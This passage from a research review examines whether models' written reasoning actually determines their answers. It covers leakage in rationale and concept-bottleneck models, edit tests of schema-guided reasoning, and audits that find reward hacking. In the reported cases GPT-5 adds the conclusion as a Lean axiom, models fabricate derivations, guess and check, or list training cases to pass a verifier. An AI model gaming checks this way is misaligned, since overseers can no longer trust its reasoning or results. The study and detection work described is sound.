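This low threshold depends on three generous assumptions. The first is that there are no false alarms. If the checker wrongly rejects a share f of the honest derivations that reach the right answer, honest solving earns 0.60(1 − f), and the threshold rises to 0.2 + 0.8f. For any h and s, with s no greater than h, the condition is

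d > 1 − (s/h)(1 − f)

The table gives the lowest useful detection rate when the guess is right 75% of the time.

| Success rate of honest solving | No false alarms | 10% false alarms | 25% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

The threshold depends more on how hard the task is than on false alarms. When the model can rarely solve a problem, the checker has to catch nearly every fabrication, and shortcuts are also worth most on these problems.

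The second assumption, that detection does not depend on whether the guess is right, is probably false in practice. A derivation that ends in a wrong number must contain an error, but one that ends in the right number may contain no obvious error. A checker will therefore tend to catch fabrications that reach a wrong answer, which receive no reward anyway. If it catches all of these and no others, it catches 25% of fabrications, which is above the 20% threshold, but the policy's average reward is still 0.75. A developer therefore needs to know the detection rate among fabrications that reach the right answer.

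The third assumption is that a model always follows the same policy. A model that notices when its derivation has failed can choose to fabricate only then. It keeps the 0.60 from honest solving and adds 0.30(1 − d) from the remaining 40% of prompts. This beats honest solving for every d below 1, because honest solving earns nothing on those prompts. To remove the incentive, the developer would have to penalize rejected traces, not just withhold the reward. At a detection rate of 50%, the penalty would have to exceed 0.75, and if the detector raised false alarms, honest work would sometimes be penalized too.

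### Selected words that signal the label

This gap between the form of a constraint and its purpose has appeared in practice in two older families of interpretable models. In the first, a model must choose a few words from a text and base its prediction on those words alone. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) trained two networks together. The selector reads the whole text and picks words from it, and the predictor receives only these words, which form the rationale. The training loss combines the predictor's error with penalties for choosing many words and for choosing scattered ones. The training data don't label which words the selector should pick.

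On beer reviews, the method predicted the rating for appearance from 14% of the words, and 96% of those words came from sentences about appearance. A comparison model based on attention weights reached 81%. This measure shows whether the selected words come from the right part of the review, but not whether the predictor relies on their meaning.

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) describes how this arrangement can fail. The selector reads the whole text, so it may infer the label itself and encode it in its choice of words. It could, for instance, select the first word of every negative review and the last word of every positive one. The rationale would then be as short as possible and sufficient for a perfect prediction, but it would explain nothing. This is leakage, meaning that information reaches the answer through the mediator in a form its designers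 did not intend.

To make predictions more accurate, Yu and colleagues built a selector that first predicts the label from the full text and then uses that prediction to pick words. They point out that this can make the problem worse, because the selector already has a label to signal through its choice of words. When the selector could choose 10% of the words in each beer review, accuracy rose from 82.1% with the original method to 87.1%, about what a model reaches on the full text. But the share of chosen words that matched human annotations fell from 86.1% to 68.4%. Both changes are what one would expect if the selector was signalling the label.

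To fix this, they add a third network, trained to predict the label from the words left out. The selector is rewarded when this network fails, so the selector can no longer leave out the informative words and send a code instead. With this change, agreement with the human annotations returned to 85.7%, while accuracy fell by about one percentage point.

On a harder set of reviews, containing only sentences about appearance, the label-aware selector reached 87.0% accuracy from about eight words per review. A separate network reached 85.8% from the words it had left out. That doesn't prove the selector used a code, because reviews repeat themselves, and accuracy from the left-out words was still 83.1% when the selection was random. With the third network, accuracy from the left-out words fell to 73.6%, still well above the 51.3% that a network reaches with no words, so the remedy reduced the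 problem but didn't eliminate it. Yu and colleagues also prove that a rationale meeting all their conditions is an optimum of their training objective, but this doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

The remedy has no direct counterpart for a reasoning trace. A rationale divides the text into chosen and unchosen words, so one can check what the unchosen words still reveal. Writing a trace leaves the whole prompt intact, so a capable network could calculate the answer from the arithmetic expression in it, however good the derivation is.

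### Concept scores that carry more than concepts

The other family uses concepts instead of words. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained networks to predict concepts chosen by people and then to predict the final label from these concepts alone. For knee x-rays, the concepts were ten clinical measures, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. For photographs of 200 bird species, they were 112 attributes, such as wing colour. A user can correct a concept and see whether the prediction changes, which resembles editing a reasoning trace.

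The input affects the label only through the concept layer, so mediation is perfect by construction. But two of the three training schemes pass on a real-valued score for each concept instead of a yes or no. Sequential training fits the concepts first and the label afterwards. Joint training fits both at once and may adjust the concepts to improve label predictions. The error rate on bird species was 24.3% with sequential training and 19.9% with joint training, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. Part of the improvement from sequential to joint training may come from scores that contain more than the concepts they are named after.

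Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, tested for such extra information in an extreme case. The task was to tell whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, and the only two concepts were "is a four" and "is a five". They removed every four and five from the data, so the true value of both concepts was always "no" and could not help. The network that received the concept scores was right 69% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from the true values alone.

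The network had learned its concepts before the task was introduced, so nothing in its training rewarded encoding information about odd and even numbers. The information came from the scores. A score for "is a four" reflects how far an image lies from the boundary between fours and other digits. This distance varies with the shape of the digit, even among images that are clearly not fours, and the second network learned to use these differences.

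When the concepts leave out something the task requires, a jointly trained model can encode it in the scores for the other concepts. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the label was positive when at least two of three independent yes-or-no facts were true, but they gave the network concepts for only two of the facts. A standard network given the true values of those two reached 0.875, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The jointly trained concept model reached 0.999, so its two scores must have carried the third fact as well. Adding a spare, unlabelled score did not solve the problem, because the model did not reliably encode the missing fact there. In a separate experiment, decorrelating the concepts did not prevent leakage either.

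A written trace consists of discrete words, so it resembles a list of yes-or-no concepts more than a list of real-valued scores. This limits how much information each item can carry. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts captured more about simple images than they had expected, and a trace of several hundred words can carry far more information.

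Later work has tried to measure leakage as well as reduce it. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines it as the information that the scores add about the label once the yes-or-no concepts are known:

leakage = H(label | concepts) − H(label | scores, concepts)

Measuring leakage is important because leakage does not lower accuracy, so accuracy alone would not reveal it. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young", which helps it predict "male". *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) proposes a related measure but tests it mainly on synthetic data.

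A low leakage score doesn't show that a model predicts the label from its concepts, either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four kinds of concept model, using one training run of each. Three of them score between 0.05 and 0.11 on a measure of how much more the predicted concepts reveal about the label than the true concepts do. The fourth scores 0.002, but only because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts. A developer therefore has to measure both leakage and whether the model bypasses its concepts.

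*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that leakage need not be a defect, because real sets of concepts are nearly always incomplete. A model that has to recognise reptiles without a concept for scales will either fail or carry the missing information some other way. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes training such models to predict correctly when a person sets every concept by hand, so that corrections still work despite the leakage. This is a reasonable defence where accuracy is the aim, but it does little to address reward hacking. He accepts that leakage may help a model exploit spurious correlations, and sets the issue aside as one that affects neural networks generally. It remains a problem for a developer looking for shortcuts, because the labels do not reveal the leaked information.

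### Why removing the silent shortcut can still help

Defenders of mediation can accept all of this. Jia and colleagues say their training methods make shortcuts more visible in the trace but do not always eliminate them. Viteri and colleagues aim for a trace that is informative enough to produce the answer, not a full record of the model's computation.

Of the four policies, the silent shortcut still earns 0.75 without mediation, because even a perfect step checker passes it. With mediation but no checker, the disclosed and fabricated shortcuts earn 0.75. Honest solving can earn more than the shortcuts only when both are in place, subject to the assumptions about the checker. Requiring the answer to match the last line of the trace would stop the crudest silent shortcuts, but a model could get around this rule by leaving its derivation unfinished.

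The checker can also be useful when it is far too weak to change what the reward favours. Suppose it catches 5% of fabricated derivations and raises no false alarms. It would flag about ten out of 200 fabricated derivations, which is enough to alert a developer, who can then remove the professor's line from the prompts. Without mediation, a model could answer the same 200 prompts from the professor's guess and leave nothing in its traces to flag. This advantage shrinks quickly if the checker raises false alarms. If it also flagged 5% of honest derivations, ten flags in 200 would be no evidence of a shortcut.

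## Tests on existing models: editing the intermediate structure

Lanham and colleagues tested whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by inserting mistakes into the reasoning and by cutting it short. The results of such edits can be hard to interpret because free-form prose rarely determines what the answer should become after an edit. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using tasks in which a fixed rule computes the answer from the reasoning trace.

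In schema-guided reasoning, a model fills in a set structure, such as a rubric or a checklist, before it gives its decision. Part of its appeal is that people should be able to control the decision by editing the structure. For example, a teacher who disagrees with one line of a rubric should be able to change it and get a different grade. This works only if the decision depends on the structure.

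### How the test works

| Benchmark | Task | Structure the model fills in | Rule that gives the answer | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | Grade a student's chemistry answer | True/False rubric of 6 to 8 lines | Count the lines marked True | 1,233 |
| AVeriTeC | Check a factual claim | Yes/no answers to 1 to 7 sub-questions | Combine the answers into a verdict | 178 |
| TabFact | Check a statement against a table | A formal query | Run the query | 1,252 |
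| CRUXEval | Predict what a short Python function returns | An execution trace, listing the variables' values line by line | Finish the calculation from the listed values | 788 |

The model first writes the structure and its decision as usual. Somov and colleagues then edit the structure, insert it as the start of the model's reply, and let the model write only the decision. The prompt P stays the same while the trace C changes.

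If the model wrote a wrong structure, the edit is a correction, which replaces that structure with the right one from the dataset. If the model's structure was right, the edit is counterfactual and changes the structure so that the rule gives a different answer.

One RiceChem question asks why each further electron takes more energy to remove from a silicon atom, and why the fifth takes so much more than the fourth. Qwen-3 8B marks seven of the eight rubric lines True for one student and gives a grade of 7, which matches the dataset's own rubric. The edit changes one line from True to False, the one on whether the student correctly explains how potential energy relates to ionization energy. Six lines are now True, so the grade should be 6, and the model writes 6. If it had graded the student's answer directly from the prompt, it would presumably have written 7 again.

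For a second student, the correct rubric has only two True lines, and the model's grade drops from 6 to 2 after the correction. The paper says the original rubric supports a grade of 6, but the printed version has four True lines. The model's first grade therefore didn't match its own rubric, although its second grade matched the corrected one.

Let f be the fixed rule, C and A the model's original structure and decision, and C\* and A\* the edited structure and the decision that follows it. The scores are

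self-consistency = share of items with A = f(C)

strong score = share of items with A = f(C) and A\* = f(C\*)

The gap between them is the share of items where the model's decision matched its own structure but not the edited one. Self-consistency alone proves little, because a model could work out both the structure and the decision from the prompt.

### What twelve models did

Somov and colleagues tested twelve open models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3, Falcon 3 and Gemma 2 families, with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters. They switched off Qwen 3's reasoning mode to make the comparison fair, so the results may not apply to models that reason at length before answering.

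They report average gaps of about 18 to 23 points on every benchmark except TabFact. On AVeriTeC, average self-consistency is 0.72 and the strong score 0.49. These averages match the paper's results for individual models only without the largest, Qwen3-235B. With all twelve included, the averages are:

| Benchmark | Consistent before the edit | Consistent after the edit | Both (strong score) | Gap |
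|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| AVeriTeC | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| TabFact | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| CRUXEval | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

The gap overstates how much editing disrupts consistency, because it counts items where a model stopped being consistent but not items where it became consistent. On RiceChem, Qwen-3 8B matched the rubric more often after the edit (0.71) than before (0.63), yet it still has a gap of 11 points. A model that sometimes miscounts will show a gap even if it always uses the rubric. The fall in overall consistency is better evidence, and it is large on AVeriTeC and CRUXEval but only five points on RiceChem. TabFact's gap is small mainly because the models' answers seldom matched their own queries even before the edit.

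The most striking result is for Qwen3-235B on CRUXEval, where self-consistency is 0.74 and the strong score is 0.16. The reason may be that the model can work out the answer from the code in the prompt without using the trace. For example, one simple function in the paper adds 1 to its input, stores the result as y, and returns y × 2. Called with 3, it sets y = 4 and returns 8. If an edit changes the trace to y = 7, the trace implies 14, but a model that can run the code from the prompt can still answer 8.

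This direct route improves as models get better at reading code. On CRUXEval, the gap is 13 points for the smallest Qwen 3 model, 42 for the 32-billion-parameter model and 58 for the largest. On RiceChem, it shrinks from 27 points for the smallest to 13 for the largest. A RiceChem grade is a count of particular rubric lines, which is hard to guess from the student's answer, so a stronger model gains mostly by counting more reliably. Fact-checking is more like the code task, since models averaged 0.82 accuracy on AVeriTeC without any checklist. Size doesn't fully explain the gap, because Llama-3.1 70B has a gap of only 17 points on CRUXEval, despite a self-consistency of 0.60.

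### Harmful edits, corrections and the choice of items

Most models followed counterfactual edits more often than corrections. The difference was clearest on RiceChem and TabFact and smallest on AVeriTeC. This is a problem for human oversight, because a doctor or teacher would usually step in to correct an error rather than introduce one.

Somov and colleagues observe that an edit disturbs an existing answer more reliably than it repairs a wrong one, and that the effect depends on whether the prompt offers another way to reach the answer. This other way cannot easily explain the asymmetry by itself. A model that judges a student's work again from the prompt may well repeat its first judgment, right or wrong, so it would return to its old grade after a harmful edit just as it would after a correction.

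A simpler explanation is that corrections and damaging edits are compared on different items. Corrections go only to items where the model's structure was wrong, and these are probably harder. They may have longer traces or more confusing tables, and the right decision may be harder to reach from any structure. Separating the effect of an edit's direction from the item's difficulty would require giving the model both a correct and a damaged structure for every item, whatever it wrote at first.

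Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, warn of a similar problem with measuring faithfulness only on questions that the model answered correctly. They gave models chains of integer operations, then separately gave them the same tasks with one intermediate value changed, and checked for the new right answer. Let R be 1 if the model solves the original task and 0 otherwise, and let E be the same for the changed task. Restricting the score to correct originals shifts it by

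Pr(E = 1 | R = 1) − Pr(E = 1) = Cov(E, R) / Pr(R = 1)

The covariance on the right is positive when the model tends to succeed or fail on both versions of a task. GLM-5.3 solved 515 of 1,000 original tasks and 507 of the changed ones, and it solved 299 in both versions. Its score on the changed tasks is therefore 50.7% overall, but 58.1% (299/515) on those whose original version it solved. Counting only those tasks raises the score by 7.4 points without any change in the model.

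The shift was positive for all four models that made errors on the original tasks, but individually significant, in the statistical sense, for only two. Part of the shift arises because correctly answered tasks tend to have fewer operations. Differences in the number of operations account for about 43% of GLM-5.3's shift, though this doesn't prove that difficulty caused it. Pan and Pan edited the task text rather than the model's own trace, so their score reflects arithmetic skill as well as responsiveness to the edit. The formula still holds, and they recommend scoring all traces wherever the right response to an edit is known. A developer worried about reward hacking has some reason to look at the correct answers separately, since training reinforces those, but shouldn't treat the result as representative of the model's behaviour in general.

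### When ignoring an edit is good judgement

An edited structure is an unnatural input because the model's own reply then contains a line that the model did not write and that the prompt contradicts. In the code example, y = 7 is wrong because 3 + 1 is 4. A careful programmer who found that line in their notes would recalculate and answer 8, yet the test counts 8 as a failure. An answer of 8 shows that the prompt can override the trace, but not that the model ignores the trace when the trace is correct.

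A model can also pass the test with a fabricated derivation. It could decide on a grade of 7 first, mark seven rubric lines True to fit, and still give a grade of 6 when someone switches one of those lines to False.

Somov and colleagues recognise part of this problem. Their standard prompt doesn't mention editing, so a model may treat the conflict as a mistake in the prompt. They therefore tried two stronger versions. In one, they warn the model that the structure may have been altered and should take priority over the original context. In the other, they call the structure "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH" and tell the model to follow it even against common sense.

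The paper concludes that stronger instructions give limited and inconsistent gains. That is a fair summary for the two 8-billion-parameter models it discusses most, but its full results show larger gains for some bigger models. On AVeriTeC, the most forceful prompt raised the strong score from 0.46 to 0.65 for Qwen-3 14B, from 0.50 to 0.76 for Qwen-3 32B and from 0.59 to 0.75 for Llama-3.1 70B. These models could follow the edited checklist, and much of the original gap seems to have come from uncertainty about which source to follow. On CRUXEval the instructions barely helped, and Qwen3-235B fell from 0.16 to 0.14.

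The same model's strong score on AVeriTeC fell from 0.10 to 0.01, and its accuracy fell from 0.40 to zero. Guessing between "Supported" and "Refuted" would score far above zero, so its answers were probably in a format the scoring program could not read. Some of what the benchmark records as unfaithfulness may be a failure to follow the output format.

The other remedy, direct preference optimisation (DPO), changes the model's weights. Developers supply pairs of responses and train the model to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Here the preferred response follows the edited structure, and the rejected one keeps the original decision. The two models that Somov and colleagues trained this way have strong scores in the table.

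| Benchmark | Qwen-3 8B: standard prompt | Qwen-3 8B: strongest prompt | Qwen-3 8B: DPO | Llama-3.1 8B: standard prompt | Llama-3.1 8B: strongest prompt | Llama-3.1 8B: DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| AVeriTeC | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| TabFact | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| CRUXEval | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.34 |

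Training on edits worked better than asking, but only Qwen on RiceChem improved by a large amount. Llama's gain on CRUXEval is uncertain because the standard deviation across three training runs was 0.14. On AVeriTeC, Qwen's accuracy rose from 0.63 to 0.92 and its self-consistency from 0.72 to 0.93, but its strong score fell slightly, so the gap between self-consistency and the strong score widened from 41 to 64 points. A developer who looked only at accuracy and self-consistency would have thought the training had succeeded.

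### Letting a program take the last step

The most effective remedy was to have an external tool make the final decision. After filling in the structure, the model passes it to the tool, which applies the fixed rule. For a chemistry rubric, the model sends a list such as [True, False, True] and the tool returns the grade. The model can still ignore an edit by sending its original list, but it can no longer write its own grade.

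In most combinations of model and benchmark, the gap fell below 3 points. The main exceptions were small models that struggled to write a correct call, with gaps of 26 points for Gemma-2 2B and 18 for Falcon-3 3B on RiceChem. The size of the improvement is less certain because this part of the paper reports larger starting gaps than the main results do, such as 63 points instead of 41 for Qwen-3 8B on AVeriTeC.

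Somov and colleagues take the improvement as evidence that much of the gap came from difficulty in applying the rule, but on CRUXEval they take it as confirmation that strong models had been bypassing the trace. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because the gap should shrink under either one. The tool does the calculation for the model and also stops it from answering directly from the prompt.

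The tool also made the models less accurate on three of the four benchmarks. Average accuracy fell from 0.49 to 0.28 on TabFact, from 0.59 to 0.50 on AVeriTeC and from 0.40 to 0.30 on CRUXEval, and rose by one point on RiceChem. This is probably because a model that wrote a faulty query could still answer correctly by reading the table, whereas the tool runs the faulty query. Preventing models from answering directly from the input blocks legitimate answers like these as well as shortcuts.

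An earlier paper, *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023), also gave the last step to a program. A language model translated each question into a program, which a deterministic solver then ran. Asked whether a pear would sink in water, for example, the model recalls the two densities and writes them as logical statements, and the solver compares them. With OpenAI's Codex as the translator, this raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems from 63.3% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning to 72.3%. When the model had to work out the answer from its own program, without the solver, accuracy dropped by 50.8 points. For that model at least, carrying out a calculation in text was a serious obstacle, which lends some support to the first of Somov and colleagues' explanations.

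A deterministic last step guarantees mediation. If the answer A is always f(C), the model can't bypass C at that step, however capable it is, and any edit that changes f(C) will change the answer.

The guarantee covers only what the solver executes. Lyu and colleagues' programs include plain-English comments that break the question into parts and explain each one. The solver ignores these comments, and nothing in the main experiments forces them to agree with the code. Someone who reads only the comments could be misled about how the program reached its answer.

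It also does not cover how the model makes the structure, a translation stage that Lyu and colleagues call "opaque". In the arithmetic task, a one-line program that returns the professor's guess would run perfectly. Even without a shortcut, a faulty program can give a right answer. When asked whether Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success, the model correctly answered "True", but it relied partly on the false statement that Pakistan includes Afghanistan and India. This example comes from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions on which human judges found the reasoning fully correct for only 66.7% of the right answers, though some of their objections were mistaken. *Logic-LM* (2023), which translates logic problems for a solver in the same way, states that its reasoning is faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct".

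Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) studied how models use this freedom in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*. They gave 303 logic problems in English to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. The models had to translate the premises into axioms for Lean, a program that checks proofs, and then prove or refute the conclusion. Lean checks that a proof follows from its axioms, but it cannot check whether the axioms match the English premises.

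Kim and colleagues found no evidence of systematic gaming when a model wrote the axioms and the proof together. The models usually reported failure instead of forcing a proof, even when the prompt told them which answer to prove and hinted that a literal translation might not be enough. But when the models had to settle the axioms first and write the proof in a second stage, GPT-5 added axioms of its own in 107 of 909 attempts, and in more than half of these the new axiom was the conclusion itself. It tended to do this after earlier attempts at a proof had failed. It was able to add axioms because it wrote out the complete code again in the second stage, and only an instruction protected the original axioms. An automatic comparison of the two versions exposes the additions.

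DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed its axioms in the second stage, but it sometimes mistranslated the premises in the first. In one problem, a premise was about winning at a place and the conclusion was about winning at an event. The model wrote in its reasoning that reading the premise as being about the event "would make the theorem trivial", and then used that reading. Lean accepted the proof, and comparing the two stages would not have revealed the error because the axioms were wrong from the start.

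## Audits of models' answers: proper-looking reasoning around a shortcut

Somov and colleagues edited a model's reasoning and observed how the answer changed. An auditor instead leaves the reasoning as the model wrote it and checks whether the model derived the answer that way. Audits of science problems and logic puzzles have found many answers that received full marks even though the model did not derive them, often with the shortcut visible in the reasoning. When the shortcut isn't visible, an auditor can still look for it by measuring how much of the reasoning the model needs before it can answer.

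### Guess-and-check answers to science problems

Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, audited 3,528 solutions by eleven models to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The problems came from olympiad-style contests and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. They count a solution as a hack if its final answer is right but the model guesses, searches or recalls instead of deriving at a step the problem is meant to test. The shortcut must also fall outside the methods experts accept for that step and leave the answer without independent support. Trying out candidates can therefore be acceptable in one problem and a hack in another.

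The task in one chemistry problem was to identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass. The model recalled thallium sulphate, confirmed that it fits and stopped. The carbonate (87%) and the nitrate (77%) don't fit, but the model never calculated their percentages, so it had no grounds for excluding them. In a sound solution to a similar problem, the model derived an equation relating the masses in the compound, then tried iron and used the equation to rule out the alternatives.

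What counts as a hack is less clear in mathematics. Another problem gives a 32-digit number and asks which six consecutive primes multiply to give it. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested the odd numbers nearby for primality and multiplied sequences of primes until one matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because it replaces number theory with a search. But a whole number has only one prime factorization, so six primes with the right product must be the answer. The auditors' label depends more on the method they expected than on any gap in the proof.

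The judges in this audit read only the problem and the written solution, so they could find a shortcut only if it showed in the text. In a physics problem about the shape of a hanging elastic rope, the model wrote that time was short, recalled that the curve is a parabola and added a two-line justification. A mediation constraint wouldn't prevent this, because the answer depends on what the model wrote and the fault lies in the inference.

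| Model | Right answers (%) | Share of right answers flagged as hacks (%) | Right and not flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1 | 21.0 | 38.0 |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9 | 11.0 | 41.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7 | 23.9 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 45.6 | 17.8 | 37.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0 | 8.2 | 40.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0 | 21.2 | 33.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4 | 19.5 | 30.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0 | 23.7 | 26.0 |
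| GPT-5.2 | 19.6 | 19.0 | 15.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 11.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1 | 44.1 | 5.7 |

Ren and colleagues report that the flagged share rises steeply as models get weaker, but the steep rise comes mainly from the two weakest models. Seven of the eleven models have flagged shares between 17.8% and 23.9%, including GPT-5.5, the most accurate, and GPT-5.2, the third weakest.

Problem difficulty affects the rate more. The judges flagged 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% to contest problems and 37.4% to Humanity's Last Exam questions. These rates include wrong answers, although the definition covers only right ones. The paper's overall rate of 33.2% matches the average for the six models tested first, but the average for all eleven is 28.6%.

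Ren and colleagues also told three of the models not to take shortcuts and let them decline problems they could not solve rigorously. Under the strictest instructions, the flagged share fell from 22.3% to 6.9% and accuracy from 41.5% to 33.3%, while the models declined 22.5% of the problems. The share of answers that were right and not flagged also fell, from 34.7% to 31.3%. Apparently, the models had guessed mostly where they had no derivation. But on contest mathematics, one of the milder instructions raised the share of right, unflagged answers from 51.9% to 56.2%.

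### How reliable the audit was

A panel of three models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, judged the solutions by majority vote. No model judged its own solutions, so a panel member's solution was flagged only if both other members agreed. This makes flags rarer for panel members and may explain part of Gemini's low figure.

To test the panel, Ren and colleagues had experts with doctorates label 300 solutions, one expert per solution. The panel agreed with the experts 75.4% of the time. Calling every solution clean would have agreed with them 64.8% of the time. The panel found 63 of the 103 hacks the experts identified, or 61.2%. It also flagged 32 of the 190 solutions they considered clean, so about a third of its flags were wrong by their standard. It did worst in chemistry, where it found only 44% of the hacks.

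The paper presents its rates as lower bounds because the panel missed more hacks than it falsely reported. But whether the panel undercounts depends on how common hacks are. If its error rates were the same everywhere, it would overcount whenever hacks made up less than about 30% of the solutions. The error rates are clearly different on textbook problems, where the panel flagged almost nothing, so the direction of the error for any single model is uncertain. A separate correction, which reweighted the expert labels to match the full set of solutions, gives better support for an undercount. It covered three of the stronger models, as graded by an earlier single-model judge, and raised the estimated hack rate from 31% to about 37% in mathematics and from 21% to about 38% in chemistry.

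Many of the misses came from text that looked like a derivation. In one solution, the model claimed to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime. The earlier judge accepted the claim, but the expert did the arithmetic and found that the number is 23² × 1867.

### Lists in place of rules

In logic, a program can do the auditing. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models descriptions of trains, some eastbound and some westbound, and asked for a general rule that explains the directions. A small example in the style of their tasks has three trains:

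| Train | Car | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| train0 | red | east |
| train1 | blue | west |
| train2 | red | east |

A real rule would be "a train is eastbound if it has a red car", written as a line of logic code:

`eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_color(C, red).`

A model can instead list the eastbound trains:

`eastbound(train0). eastbound(train2).`

A verifier that only compares directions accepts both the rule and the list, because both put train0 and train2 in the east and leave train1 out. To separate them, Helff and colleagues rename the trains and cars but keep the colours the same. If the trains become t7, t8 and t9, the rule still picks out t7 and t9, but the list refers to trains that no longer exist, so it marks none as eastbound and fails. An answer counts as a shortcut if it passes on the original task and fails on the renamed one. The test needs only the final answer, so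 it works on models whose developers don't release the reasoning.

GPT-5 once wrote a list in the form of a rule, saying that a train is eastbound if it contains this particular car, or that one, and so on through the examples. Helff and colleagues see signs of pressure to conceal the exploit. But the instructions asked for a rule, so a model that had only a list might put it in that form without trying to hide the exploit.

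They ran each model on 1,000 tasks, 250 in each of four tiers of difficulty.

| Model | Shortcuts in 1,000 tasks | Shortcuts in the hardest 250 | Hardest tasks solved by a real rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 83 | 59 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 | 18 | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 368 | 184 | 3% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 13 | 7 | 2% |
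| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 0 | 2% |

Nine other models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, took no shortcuts. GPT-5 nano would have passed the simple verifier on about 77% of the hardest tasks, but it found a real rule for 3% of them. With more thinking time, GPT-5 mini found more real rules and also took more shortcuts.

### Whether reinforcement learning is the cause

An audit can show that a model did not derive its answer as presented, but not what in its training led to this. Ren and colleagues conjecture that reinforcement learning is the cause, reasoning that guessing and checking always beats giving up when only the final answer counts. Their comparison of successive model versions doesn't settle the matter, because new versions differ in much more than the amount of reinforcement learning. The flagged rate fell from 49.5% to 37.0% across three GPT versions, and from 50.3% to 20.4% across three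 versions of Claude Opus before rising to 35.2% in the next.

Helff and colleagues go further and say shortcuts are specific to models trained by reinforcement learning against a verifier. Some of their evidence supports this, since OLMo-3.1 took shortcuts and OLMo-3, which had a shorter run of such training, took none. But both sizes of OLMo-3 did have this training. Helff and colleagues can also only presume how OpenAI trained its models, and GPT-5 nano alone accounts for about three-quarters of all the shortcuts.

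To find the cause, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model for about 500 steps. One copy earned its reward from the simple verifier and the other from the verifier with renamed trains. The first copy's scores under the two verifiers rose together until about step 250. Its score under the simple verifier then kept rising while the other levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points on a scale that goes up to 10. For the second copy, the gap stayed near zero.

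This is good evidence that a flawed verifier can teach a model to list cases, but it comes from one run of each kind on one small model and can't show how GPT-5 nano came to do this. A better reward fixed the problem. Mediation would not have helped, as with the lookup table in the code-repair task.

### How early the answer is settled

Renaming needs a task with arbitrary names in it, and a reader of traces needs some sign in the text. TRACE (truncated reasoning AUC evaluation), the method that Wang, Joshi and colleagues developed, relies on timing instead. It cuts a reasoning trace off at a series of points, forces the model to answer at each one and records the average reward. The score is the area under the resulting curve:

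TRACE score = average over t from 0 to 1 of E[reward | P, first fraction t of C]

Suppose an honest derivation gets no reward when it is cut off before the 80% mark and full reward when it is cut off later. Its score is 0.2. A response that copies an answer from the prompt might get full reward from the 10% mark onwards, for a score of 0.9. Lanham and colleagues cut traces short in the same way to compare models and tasks. TRACE does this to single responses and records the reward, so it can also detect a wrong answer that a faulty checker accepts. It flags a response whose score is higher than the average for the same model before reinforcement learning.

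Wang, Joshi and colleagues tested this on small models that they had trained to exploit known loopholes. In one loophole, the right answer appeared before each mathematics problem. They replaced it with a wrong answer and marked the model's original response as a hack if the model then failed. In another loophole, the checker accepted any negative number as well as the right answer. One model calculated 115,200, left its reasoning unchanged and answered −115,200. The model bypassed its reasoning at the last step, so comparing the answer with the last line of reasoning would expose the hack. TRACE detects it because the model also gives negative answers when forced to answer early.

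TRACE detected shortcuts more accurately than larger models that read the traces, as measured by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and reaches 1 when detection is perfect. For a 3-billion-parameter model that had learned to copy printed answers in mathematics, TRACE scored close to 1.0, while a 72-billion-parameter reader levelled off near 0.7. In programming, where the prompt contained a full solution, TRACE scored about 0.6 and a 32-billion-parameter reader less than 0.1. TRACE still scored above 0.8 when only about a quarter of the training problems contained the answer.

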